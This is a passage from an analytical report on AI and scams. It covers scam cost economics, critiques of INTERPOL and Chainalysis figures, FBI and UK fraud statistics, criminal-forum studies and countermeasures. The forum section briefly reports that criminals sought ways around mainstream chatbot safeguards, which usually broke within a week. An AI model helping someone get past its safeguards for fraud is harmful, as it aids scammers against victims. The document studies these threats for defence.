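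Phone calls cost more. *Game of Phones* (2026), a study of software that keeps phone scammers talking, estimates 10 to 30 cents for each automated conversation. A scammer's software would presumably cost about the same to run.

A romance that lasts for weeks needs far more text than a furniture sale, which may help explain why insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was cheaper than paying for AI models. Scam centres also keep h low by underpaying or not paying their workers, so replacing them with AI would save less than it would for a gang that pays ordinary wages.

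Scams that take large sums would gain less from AI, because their labour costs are small relative to what they take. Gressel and colleagues report that victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 2% of the people who reply eventually pay $50,000 each, and each conversation costs $200 in staff time, the average reply brings in $1,000, for a margin of $800. Cutting the labour cost to $20 raises the margin to $980, an increase of 22.5%. Lower labour costs make the most difference to scams that steal small sums, some of which were not profitable before.

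### Why crude messages could pay

If AI makes replies more valuable, it should also change how scammers write their first messages. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) asks why so many scam emails told the same absurd story. In one online collection, scammers claimed the money was in Nigeria in 51% of the emails and named a different West African country in another 34%, although "Nigerian scam" was already one of Google's suggested searches. The stolen millions were invented, so the scammers could just as easily have claimed to be in Switzerland.

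Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurdity of a scam email saves the scammer money. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who answers takes hours. That time is wasted on people who play along for a while and then back out. An outlandish story puts off nearly all of them at the start and leaves the few who are gullible enough to pay.

In this argument, pursuing everybody makes sense only if the share of people who would pay is greater than C ÷ (G + C), where G is the net gain from a successful attempt and C is the cost of a failed one. If 1% would pay, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. This is the same rule as s × v > h, with G as the sum kept minus the cost of the conversation. Herley thought that perhaps one person in 10,000, or far fewer, would pay in scams like the Nigerian one, so a scammer who answered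 everyone would go broke.

The invented scam can show the effect. Suppose that a cruder message gets 300 replies instead of 2,000, but 30 of the 40 people who would have paid are still among them:

| Message | Profit with staff | Profit when mostly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing: 2,000 replies, 40 pay | −$5,000 | $3,000 |
| Crude: 300 replies, 30 pay | $1,500 | $1,850 |

When staff run the scam, only the crude message is profitable, because it puts off nearly 1,700 people who would have wasted the workers' time. Automation makes those people so cheap to deal with that the scammer earns more from the convincing message, which brings in ten extra victims. Herley noted that when a failed attempt costs nothing, "there's little point in restraint", and gave spam as an example.

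Some scams reached that point without language models. The texts about unpaid road tolls that flooded American phones in 2025 sent people to a fake website to enter their card details, so the scammers didn't have to pay anyone to talk to victims. According to a Chainalysis analysis republished by Asia Times, Google's lawsuit against the group behind the texts alleges that 330,000 were sent in a single day. Cheap AI conversation would bring the costs of scams that need a dialogue closer to those of the toll texts.

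Making failed attempts cheaper would also remove some of the protection that people get from belonging to a small group. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer who can spot likely payers fairly well finds it worthwhile to pursue 34% of them. If the same potential victims are spread over 20 groups that each need a separate approach, the figure drops to about 2%, because each group contains too few to justify the effort. Cutting the cost of a failed attempt to a twentieth would roughly cancel out that drop. Speakers of less common languages are one plausible case, since a model can write to them as cheaply as to anyone else.

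Beginners would face less risk too. Herley calculated that if each attempt costs $20 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first victim pays. At 50 cents an attempt, the same money would cover 20,000 conversations, enough to find about 20 victims.

Herley's explanation has never had much direct evidence. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted emails without knowing which ones worked. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because they can't afford anything better, and few of them succeed. Polished scam messages would not show which explanation is right, because both predict them once scammers have AI. AI reduces the work of answering replies, and it also lets beginners with little money write well.

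The underlying point about costly conversations is better supported, because scam centres screen people in the first few exchanges and drop the unpromising ones. If automation spreads, that screening should become less strict, and scam centres could spend weeks on people whom a worker would once have dropped on the first day.

Herley also thought that scammers' need to avoid wasted conversations could be used against them. Decoys that answer scammers but never pay make real victims harder to find, and Herley calculated that where victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer could reduce the number found more than a thousandfold. Automated decoys like those in *Game of Phones* would be very cost-effective against staff who cost $5 a conversation, but they lose most of that advantage against software that costs as little as they do. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026)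 accordingly treats the contest as a game of strategy in which both sides have AI agents. A decoy could still do real damage if it reached the senior specialist who handles the theft, because that person's time remains scarce.

### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

Illustrative calculations can show how AI might raise profits, but not whether it has. As evidence that it has, people usually cite a figure from INTERPOL, which announced in March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The announcement gave no source. INTERPOL's full report, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), says slightly more cautiously that AI-enabled schemes "are estimated to be" 4.5 times more profitable, and credits a Chainalysis article of 13 January in a footnote.

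That article is the analysis Asia Times republished. Chainalysis looked at scam operations that take cryptocurrency and checked which had visibly paid Chinese vendors of AI tools, many of whom sell face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models on Telegram. Operations with such a payment took in $3.2 million on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without one.

Both figures are revenue. Chainalysis can see money arriving in a scammer's wallets, but it has no accounts showing what the scammer spent on staff, rent, bribes and laundering. If the larger operation had spent $2.8 million and the smaller one $319,000, each would have made a profit of $400,000.

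PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* changed "revenue" to "profitable" in January, before INTERPOL used the number, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* kept "revenue". After INTERPOL's announcement, Rozana Spokesman's *Global Fraud Losses Hit USD 442 Billion* moved further from the original claim and described AI-driven fraud as about 4.5 times more dangerous.

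A bigger problem is that Chainalysis compared different operations with each other. Nobody followed the same operation before and after it bought AI, although The Next Web described the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". Large gangs have more money for tools and more uses for them. They also make more payments, which gives investigators more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor.

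Differences in size alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that AI tools don't increase revenue, and that big operations take in $5 million and small ones $500,000. Suppose also that 60% of the operations with a visible AI purchase are big, compared with 5% of the rest. The buyers would then average $3.2 million and the others $725,000, almost exactly what Chainalysis found. These proportions are invented but not far-fetched.

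Chainalysis's other comparisons make this explanation more likely. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. If these multiples measured how much each tool helps its buyer, a phishing kit costing less than $500 would be about 150 times as valuable as AI. It is much more plausible that the scammers who bought these tools were already running bigger operations.

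The daily figures also suggest that the higher revenue came from more transfers. Operations linked to AI vendors had a median daily revenue of $4,838, against $518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. Both gaps are about ninefold, which suggests that the typical payment was about the same size in each group. The comparison is rough because the revenue figures are medians and the transfer figures are averages. Chainalysis concludes that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes scams more persuasive. Its figures don't show how much each effect contributes, because a scammer who contacts nine times as many people and one who persuades nine times as large a share would both receive nine times as many transfers.

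The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. The comparison counts those scammers as having no link to AI, and would count scam-centre workers who use ChatGPT the same way. If the tools are useful, they have also helped some of the scammers in the group "without" AI.

Labour savings alone would rarely multiply a scam's profit by 4.5, because labour would have to have used up nearly four-fifths of the revenue left after all other costs. That is possible for a scam that was barely breaking even, but not for one with the margins in the romance-baiting example. To increase its profit that much, a large, established operation would have to find many more victims or take more from each one.

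A better test would follow each operation from before its first AI purchase and compare its growth with that of similar operations that bought no AI. Chainalysis may be able to run this test, since the public ledger records the payment dates. The results could still be misleading, because gangs may buy AI just when they are about to expand for other reasons. For now, the 4.5 figure shows that operations with visible AI purchases tend to be larger, but it provides very little evidence of what the AI did for them.

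### What still limits growth

The Next Web argues that scam networks used to need staff for every conversation, which limited how many people they could target at once, and that AI has removed this limit. If so, scammers will run into other limits.

One limit is the supply of people who will answer. In the automated example, contacting another person is worthwhile as long as the expected margin from a reply covers the one-cent cost of the message, which holds until the reply rate for the next batch of people has fallen from 2% to about 0.3%. A scammer seeking the most profit will therefore keep going well past the best prospects, sending more messages while a smaller share of them succeed. As people receive more of these messages, they may also learn to ignore unexpected ones, including honest ones.

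Scammers can partly get around the shortage by returning to people who have already paid instead of finding new victims. INTERPOL describes "recovery" frauds, in which someone posing as a lawyer, police officer or recovery agent offers to get the lost money back.

Blocking payments greatly reduces an automated scam's profit because it lowers v. In the automated example, the profit would disappear if banks stopped or recovered three-eighths of the money, however cheap the conversations were. But international recovery is still small. I-GRIP, INTERPOL's system for stopping payments across borders, handled somewhat more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025, far fewer than the number of scam payments that British banks alone record.

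Laundering capacity is a less firm limit because it has been growing. In early 2022, less than 1% of the romance-baiting money that Chainalysis traced to launderers went through Chinese-language networks. Two years later their share was just over 20%, and it stayed above 10% throughout 2025. Over the same period, scammers used the big cryptocurrency exchanges less, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds.

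AI could loosen this limit too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* notes that many mules don't know what they are involved in, because criminals recruit them through job offers and romance scams. Software can make these recruiting conversations cheaper in the same way, but the mule's bank can still close the account.

Competition may be the main limit on how much individual scammers gain from AI. Anyone can buy the tools, and INTERPOL says that low start-up costs already attract people from a wide range of economic backgrounds. When a new tool makes a scam profitable, more people will run it, often on the same potential victims, until the least capable scammers barely cover their costs. Much of the gain would then go to whoever controls what remains scarce, such as reliable launderers, verified accounts and specialists who can complete a large theft. The public could lose much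 more money while the average scammer earned little more than before.

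## What the official counts show

If AI has made scams much cheaper to run, people should be reporting more of them. If it has made scammers more persuasive, victims should probably also be losing larger sums. Most official statistics give both the number of cases and the total lost, so they can help separate these effects, but they are much less useful for finding out whether AI was the cause.

### Cases and losses

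The main American figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. The total for 2024 was 859,532, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so complaints rose by 17%. Losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion, and the average loss per complaint rose by about 7% to $20,700.

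These totals include extortion, data breaches and other crimes that are not scams. The FBI's figures for four types of scam give a clearer picture. (In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to divert a company's payment.)

| Type of scam | Complaints 2023 | Complaints 2024 | Complaints 2025 | Loss per complaint 2023 | Loss per complaint 2024 | Loss per complaint 2025 |
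|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and false relatives | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $23,400 | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $129,200 | $123,000 |

Combined complaints about these scams rose by 65% in two years, while the average loss fell by 5%. This fits the claim about volume better than the claim that scammers have become more persuasive. Investment scams are the clearest case, with 52% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 and 14% less money lost per complaint. Cheaper conversations could produce that pattern by making it worthwhile for scammers to pursue people with less money. The pattern could also appear if people who lost smaller sums became more willing to complain.

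Phishing complaints, by contrast, fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, although phishing messages are where AI most clearly cuts a scammer's costs. The fall is weak evidence of a decline in phishing, because phishing complaints from people known to be over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 over the same two years. A change in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI sorts them, is a more plausible explanation than scammers targeting older people 17 times as often while losing interest in everyone else.

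The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports from consumers, counted $12.5 billion in losses for 2024. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of criminal forums, gives the same figure. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that the commission counted $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same victim can report to both agencies.

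In British bank figures, by contrast, the average loss to a scam grew more than the number of scams. Tennant writes in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* that UK Finance counted more than 4 million cases of fraud in 2025, up 11%, and attributes much of the growth to AI. Only 6% of those cases were authorised fraud, the category that covers scams. Authorised cases rose by 7% and the losses from them by 19%, so the average loss rose by about 11%.

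Underreporting is also fairly unlikely to explain the 7% figure. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* explains that British banks have had to reimburse many victims of these scams since October 2024. This gives customers a good reason to report them. The figure could still miss the much larger rise in attempts that BioCatch reported.

Police figures for England, Wales and Northern Ireland look more like the American ones. Investment fraud reports rose by 31% to 34,673 in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Losses rose by about 36%, from about £649 million to £880 million, so the loss per report hardly changed. But the 31% rise implies about 26,500 reports in 2024, down from 30,130 in earlier City of London Police figures for January 2023 to January 2024. Compared with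 that earlier period, reports in 2025 were up by only about 15%.

The City of London Police also say that the increase partly reflects when victims realise what has happened, not only more fraud. Reports of romance fraud rose by 29% to 10,784. According to CIAC's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million in a year* (2026), the police attribute part of that rise to greater awareness and confidence in reporting.

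Courier fraud is a useful comparison because it is hard to automate. A caller posing as a police officer or bank employee typically persuades the victim to hand cash or cards to someone who comes to the door. Reports of courier fraud rose by nearly 10% in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *Over 70s targeted as courier fraud exceeds £21 million in 2025*. If that reflects a general rise in fraud or reporting, perhaps a third of the growth in investment and romance reports can be explained without AI, though one small category isn't enough to establish this.

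### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began labelling complaints that involve AI. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). With only one year of data, there is no trend yet.

The label means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI. A complaint about a fake company that promised profits from an AI trading system would presumably get the label, even if a person wrote every message. This matters because investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the labelled losses.

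Victims usually have no way of knowing whether a scam used AI. The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims "do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That is quite likely true, but the comparison can't prove it, because the same gap would appear if most of the scams had not used AI.

Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. The AI-labelled complaints would account for only 21% of that growth even if all the losses in them were new and would not have happened without AI. AI could account for most of the rise only if it also played a large part in the unlabelled complaints.

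The complaints that mention AI don't show that it consistently leads to larger thefts. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about 24% higher in those that mentioned AI than in the others, but among romance complaints it was about 25% lower. The higher investment losses could arise because celebrity deepfakes draw in wealthy investors, or because people who have lost a great deal write more detailed complaints.

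The data are also rough. The crime types in the FBI's AI table cover only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. The FBI gives two counts of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

### The 370% rise

The most dramatic British figure comes from Report Fraud, the national reporting service. Its first annual assessment, as quoted by RUSI, records "a 370% increase" in reports that name AI as an enabler of the fraud. According to the City of London Police, there were 193 such reports in the year to March 2025 and 956 in the following year, while losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

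A rise from 193 to 956 reports is a 395% increase, the percentage the police announcement gives. The two official figures may come from slightly different counts. If the first year had 203 reports instead of 193, the increase would be 371%. The starting number is so small that a difference of ten reports changes the result by 24 percentage points.

The increase amounts to 763 reports. Added to a base of 20,000, the same number would be a rise of less than 4%.

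AI reports are also a very small share of the total. Report Fraud received about 45,000 reports of investment and romance fraud in 2025, so the 956 AI reports would be about 2% of those two categories even if they all belonged to them. The share of all reports must be much lower. More than 180,000 victims received an outcome to their report in the first half of 2026, which suggests very roughly 360,000 reports a year, of which about one in 400 named AI. The £9.6 million in losses is about 1% of what investment fraud alone cost.

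At that scale, the entire increase could occur if about one in every 500 people making a report mentioned AI when they would not have done so a year earlier. News coverage of deepfakes or a new question on a form might prompt them to do so. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, so victims did not use the same service throughout the two years.

The rise may still be real. The police describe victims who invested after watching AI-generated videos of public figures, and such videos have become easier to make. One victim learned only from a later published warning that a celebrity's endorsement was probably AI-generated. The count will capture cases like this fairly well, because a celebrity's video can be exposed as fake. But the best-documented use of AI in scam centres is workers translating or polishing messages with ChatGPT, and the count will miss nearly all of those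 scams.

The reports can also err in the other direction, by counting scams that didn't involve AI. Some victims told the police they believed criminals had cloned their voices to get through telephone banking security. They may be right, but a stolen password or a good impersonator could have left them with the same suspicion. Both kinds of error are probably common, so nobody can use the 956 reports to estimate how many scams involved AI.

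### Crimes that nobody reports

Most victims do not appear in any official count. In Australia, about one in eight victims reports a fraud or scam, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Rise in scams*. Underreporting seems at least as common in the United States. Gallup estimates that 15 million people there lost money to a scam in 2025, while the FBI received about 453,000 complaints of online fraud.

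When so few victims report, a small increase in the share who do can look like a surge in crime. Suppose one in eight American victims (12.5%) complained to the FBI in 2024. If that share had risen to 14.7% in 2025, complaints would have risen by about 17% with no increase in crime.

Victims may also report late, or not know there is anything to report. In an operation against cryptocurrency investment scams, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims in 2025 and found that 78% did not yet realise they were being scammed. So some of the losses in any year's figures will come from scams that began a year or more earlier.

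Household surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people directly. A review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher estimated 4.1 million fraud offences in England and Wales in the year to June 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026). Jaffer, in *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters*, gives 4 million for the year to September 2025, or 41% of all crime. The two figures show no surge, but their periods share nine months, so they could hardly show one. Both figures include card theft and other fraud that does not involve persuading anyone.

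The British government's National Assessment Centre (2026) judged it "likely" that the threat from fraud grew between 2023 and 2025. It named generative AI among the tools criminals increasingly use, but did not say how much of the growth AI caused.

Forged identities should appear in the records of Cifas, a service through which British companies share cases of fraud. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports that Cifas members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, up 6%. Yet Sims reports that identity fraud, the category in which AI forgery should matter most, fell by 3%. It rose by 10% for bank accounts, so forgery may have shifted towards them. The sharpest growth Sims describes, 43%, was in "misuse of facility", which covers people who misuse their own accounts, for example by acting as money mules.

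One study, *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), compared records from before and after generative AI became publicly available and did find a change. Reports of malicious internet addresses jumped and then drifted down slightly, while reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped and kept rising. The difference was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that AI was the cause. For instance, cryptocurrency prices began to recover at about the same time, and rising prices make fake investments easier to sell.

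### The $442 billion estimate

Global totals are much less reliable than national ones. The best-known total appeared in INTERPOL's March 2026 fraud assessment, which said "one estimate suggests" losses of $442 billion in 2025, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) omitted this caution, reporting that over $442 billion "has been siphoned off" from the world economy.

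The $442 billion figure matches the one from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2025 survey and almost certainly comes from it. That survey covered losses in the previous twelve months and came out before the end of 2025. If it is the source, the figure includes part of 2024 and leaves out part of 2025.

To turn survey answers into a global total, analysts multiply the average loss per respondent by the number of adults in each market, which also multiplies any errors in the answers. The alliance's sample averaged about 1,100 people per market. If the sample was spread evenly, each American respondent represented about 240,000 adults, and one who typed $50,000 instead of $500 would have added about $12 billion to the estimated global total.

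Such mistakes do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss of less than zero and most people have lost nothing. Suppose that 50 people in a survey of 1,000 lost money, and that 2% of all respondents tick the wrong box. The survey will miss one real victim but count 19 people who lost nothing, for a total of 68 victims, which is 36% too many.

The alliance has since redesigned its questionnaire to catch these errors, and the share of adults reporting a loss fell from 23% to 9%, so the $442 billion figure is probably too high.

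According to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, INTERPOL took the opposite view and treated the estimate as a minimum because so many victims never report. Underreporting would be a good argument if the total came from police records, but a survey also reaches victims who never went to the police. Some of them may still be too embarrassed to tell an interviewer.

INTERPOL also says that its fraud-related notices and diffusions, which are requests and alerts between police forces, have risen by 54% since 2024. It offers this as evidence that police are cooperating better. More fraud may lead to more alerts, but the figure measures police activity rather than the amount of fraud.

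### What criminals write on their forums

Criminals know whether they are using AI, and many of them discuss their work online. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of what they write. Its title names two possible futures. In a stand-alone complex, AI agents run whole criminal businesses with little human help. In vibercrime, chatbots help individuals with their code but leave the business much as it was.

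The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed about 3,200 of these in detail, and one read more than 20,000 others. The team later added discussions up to July 2026.

Hughes and colleagues found much more interest in using AI for crime than success at it. Forum members made many requests for free access to chatbots advertised as built for crime, but there were few accounts of anyone using them profitably. Beginners struggled because they could not tell when the AI's code was wrong, while experienced programmers saved some time on routine work. From late 2024, forum members also complained that ways around the safeguards on mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped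 working within a week or so. Hughes and colleagues conclude that those safeguards slow criminals down, and their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic".

That advice mostly concerns hacking. The researchers found more use of AI in romance fraud, the sale of fake sexual chats, and other schemes that make little money per attempt and had relied on automation for years. Some members wanted to use AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to make a few conversations more convincing. In early 2025, one member claimed to answer messages with a cloned voice in real time and, in special cases, to appear on video calls with a false face.

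Even in these trades, AI did not seem to make money easy to earn. Members complained that some potential victims now preferred to talk to companion chatbots, and that people had become warier of automated messages. A few argued that a real person was worth more than before because everyone else was using software. If they are right, scammers can send many more messages but earn less from each.

The 2026 discussions show wider use of AI but little sign of wider profit. AI help with programming became normal, and members talked more about phone farms. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work.

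Sundriyal and colleagues studied one forum, Dread, in more depth. Dread runs on the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities devoted to fraud. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from technical tools to laundering. About 72% of the 50,761 users posted about only one stage. The 8.8% who were active in three or more stages wrote nearly half of all the posts and comments.

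This is good evidence that the people on Dread specialise, at least in what they discuss. Many of the posts are older than ChatGPT, so AI can't be the original reason they specialise. Generative AI spread quickly but unevenly, mostly through the communities that share tools, stolen data and techniques. The communities that discuss forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money remained "largely untouched". This is odd for forgery, since other criminals were openly selling AI kits for fake passports on Telegram.

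### Who is missing from the forums

The main objection to this evidence is that organised scammers do their business elsewhere, as the passport kits suggest. Dread is an English-language forum, and Sundriyal and colleagues left out the channels where particular marketplaces deal with their customers. Hughes and colleagues say their data cover neither closed groups nor larger organisations, and offer little direct insight into corporate or consumer fraud. Trafficked workers in Myanmar are unlikely to post on a hacking forum, yet all the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work.

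Hughes and colleagues found almost no market on the forums for AI agents that could run the routine side of a criminal business. When a new criminal method works, people normally start selling tools, guides and services based on it, and the forums are one of the places where they would advertise. The finding is fairly strong evidence about products meant for strangers, but much weaker evidence about a scam centre that pays for chatbots for its own staff, because its managers have nothing to sell and good reasons to keep quiet.

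The forums are therefore most informative about beginners and small operators, whom INTERPOL expects AI to bring into fraud by making it easier to start. Many of them have tried AI, but most of those who wrote about the results up to mid-2026 found that they still needed skill, accounts and a way to reach victims.

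## Warnings, filters and legal duties

It isn't possible to tell from official counts how many scams involve AI, but most defences work without that information. A phone company can block a text and a bank can hold a payment whether a person or a language model wrote the message. But defences that rely on people noticing clumsy writing or an odd voice get weaker as AI fakes improve.

### Warnings and staff training

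The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, has tested warnings against investment scams that AI had made more attractive. For its *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), researchers from the commission and the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team gave 2,010 Canadians a pretend $10,000 each. Participants had to invest all of it across the offers in six social media posts, three genuine and three scams.

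People who saw AI-enhanced scams invested 22% more in them than people who saw conventional versions did. The published percentages imply that the scams' share of the money rose from about 41% to about half. Participants would have done no worse by dividing their money equally among the six posts.

The experiment probably overstates what AI writing adds. The conventional scams contained grammar and formatting errors, which a competent human editor could also have fixed. One of the AI-enhanced posts also advertised an AI trading system, so enthusiasm for AI may explain some of the extra money. But the researchers didn't test deepfakes of real people, which might have attracted more money.

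Two more groups saw the AI-enhanced scams with some protection. People who first read a short post with a sample scam and a list of warning signs invested 10% less in the scams. A simulated browser plug-in that labelled suspicious posts as medium or high risk reduced investment in them by 31%.

In the test, the plug-in flagged all three scams and wrongly flagged only one genuine post. Real software would miss some scams, and the OSC cites research in which unlabelled posts seemed more accurate when other posts had labels. Participants seemed to react about as strongly to a medium-risk label as to a high-risk one, so false alarms could drive many customers away from honest businesses.

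The effect of advance warnings also fades. In an American study that the OSC reviewed, educational videos cut people's willingness to invest in fraudulent schemes by 44%, but the effect faded over six months unless people got a reminder. In another study, the benefit of interactive training had disappeared after ten days.

Employers usually train staff by sending fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. A randomly chosen control group saw only an error page when they clicked, while four other groups saw different kinds of lesson. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

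The choice of email made far more difference. In the control group, 1.6% of people clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

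Newer studies are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training of more than 1,300 employees cut their susceptibility to phishing by 52% in six to eight months. Without an untrained group for comparison, easier emails could explain such a fall. In San Diego, switching from the vacation email to the password email would have cut clicks by 95% without any training. The researchers tried to correct for such differences by randomizing groups and adjusting for the month, but acknowledge that some could remain.

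*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people a lesson after they click on a fake email can fail to stop them clicking on the next one. The study analysed tests on 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that the click and the lesson together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

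The added risk largely disappeared when the lesson explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email exploited, or clearly told people how to report it. Lessons that marked up the email's suspicious features made the problem slightly worse. This finding is useful against AI-written scams because a model can remove a message's spelling mistakes more easily than its attempt to get someone to act.

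### Blocking calls, texts and advertisements

Filters can stop a scam before anyone has to judge it. Some check where a message came from instead of what it says, so better AI writing doesn't help scammers get past them. A scammer abroad can make a call appear to come from a domestic number, but the phone company can see that the call entered the network from another country. It can then block the call, with exceptions for customers who are travelling.

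A scammer can put a bank's name in the sender field of a text, and the phone may file the message alongside real ones from the bank. Phone companies can prevent this by accepting sender names only from organizations that have registered them. Registration doesn't stop a scammer who uses ordinary domestic numbers, as phone farms can. Filters that look for many copies of the same text also become less useful when a language model words each copy differently.

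*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google Safe Browsing, a filter that warns people about dangerous websites, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average to do so. Many scam sites don't last long, so such late warnings may protect hardly anyone.

Advertisements are difficult to filter because the scam may not be on the page the advertiser submits. Wu and colleagues document a sponsored Google result for a television on wheels. The linked page redirected visitors after about a second to a fake shop that used the name of the supermarket chain Aldi and displayed invented trust certificates and false claims that stock was running out. Platforms can require advertisers to prove their identity, but a scammer may be able to hijack or rent an account that has already passed the check.

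### Warnings during a conversation

Once a target has replied, software can monitor the conversation and warn them, but a single warning may not be enough. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested this with a simulated voice scam. The 30 people who received one AI warning were slightly more suspicious than 30 who received none, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a useful effect.

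In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) tried to make warnings more convincing. Their software uses a language model to simulate the scammer and predict the next message, and shows the prediction only to the user. If the real messages keep resembling the predictions, the software raises its scam score. Someone offered an online job might see a prediction that the recruiter will ask for a deposit shortly before the recruiter asks for one.

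The tool helped people recognize scams, especially job scams, but Tan and colleagues found that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from AI. They trained their model mainly on conversations generated by other AI models, so it may do worse against scammers who depart from the usual script. The tool also needs access to private messages, which some people will understandably refuse.

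Even a warning after the first payment can help. Between 2013 and 2017, the government of Western Australia looked for suspicious money transfers and wrote to the senders to explain why they might be victims. According to the OSC, 73% of those who received a letter stopped sending money to the suspicious destinations, and another 13% sent less. Some would presumably have stopped anyway, so these figures overstate the letters' effect. But the letters reached people in the middle of a scam, when a general awareness campaign has often already failed.

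### Call-backs and second approvals

People can check a request for money without deciding whether a voice or face is real. In a call-back, an employee ends the conversation and phones the supposed sender. A scammer with a perfect copy of the chief executive's voice still doesn't control the chief executive's phone. The employee has to take the number from the company's own records, because the scammer will answer any number given in the request.

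This is why one call to headquarters would probably have stopped the Arup theft, however good the deepfakes were. Families can use the same method when a relative calls in distress. They can also agree on a passphrase in advance, as the OSC suggests, though a frightened person may forget to ask for it.

With a second approval, one employee prepares a payment and another has to approve it, preferably someone who took no part in the call. Suppose a good fake would persuade each of them 20% of the time. If they judge independently, it will persuade both only 4% of the time. But if the second employee trusts the first, the figure stays close to 20%. Scammers may try to prevent a second opinion, as with the nondisclosure agreement in the alleged American scheme.

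These checks take time, so companies can save them for large payments and for new or changed bank details. They don't work if a criminal has taken over the real person's phone, or if the approver is involved in the theft. They are also of little use in romance-baiting, where the victim is calling the person they mean to call. That victim would need a different check, such as whether a financial regulator has authorised the investment firm.

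### British refunds and their results

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud. Refunds are limited to £85,000 and normally due within five business days, as Sakharova explains in *The PSR's new fraud refund rules*. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for mule accounts. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) notes that refunds were previously voluntary.

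The rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses, but exclude larger businesses and international payments. A firm can refuse claims from customers who took far too little care. Victims rarely know whether the scammer used AI, and the rules don't require them to prove it.

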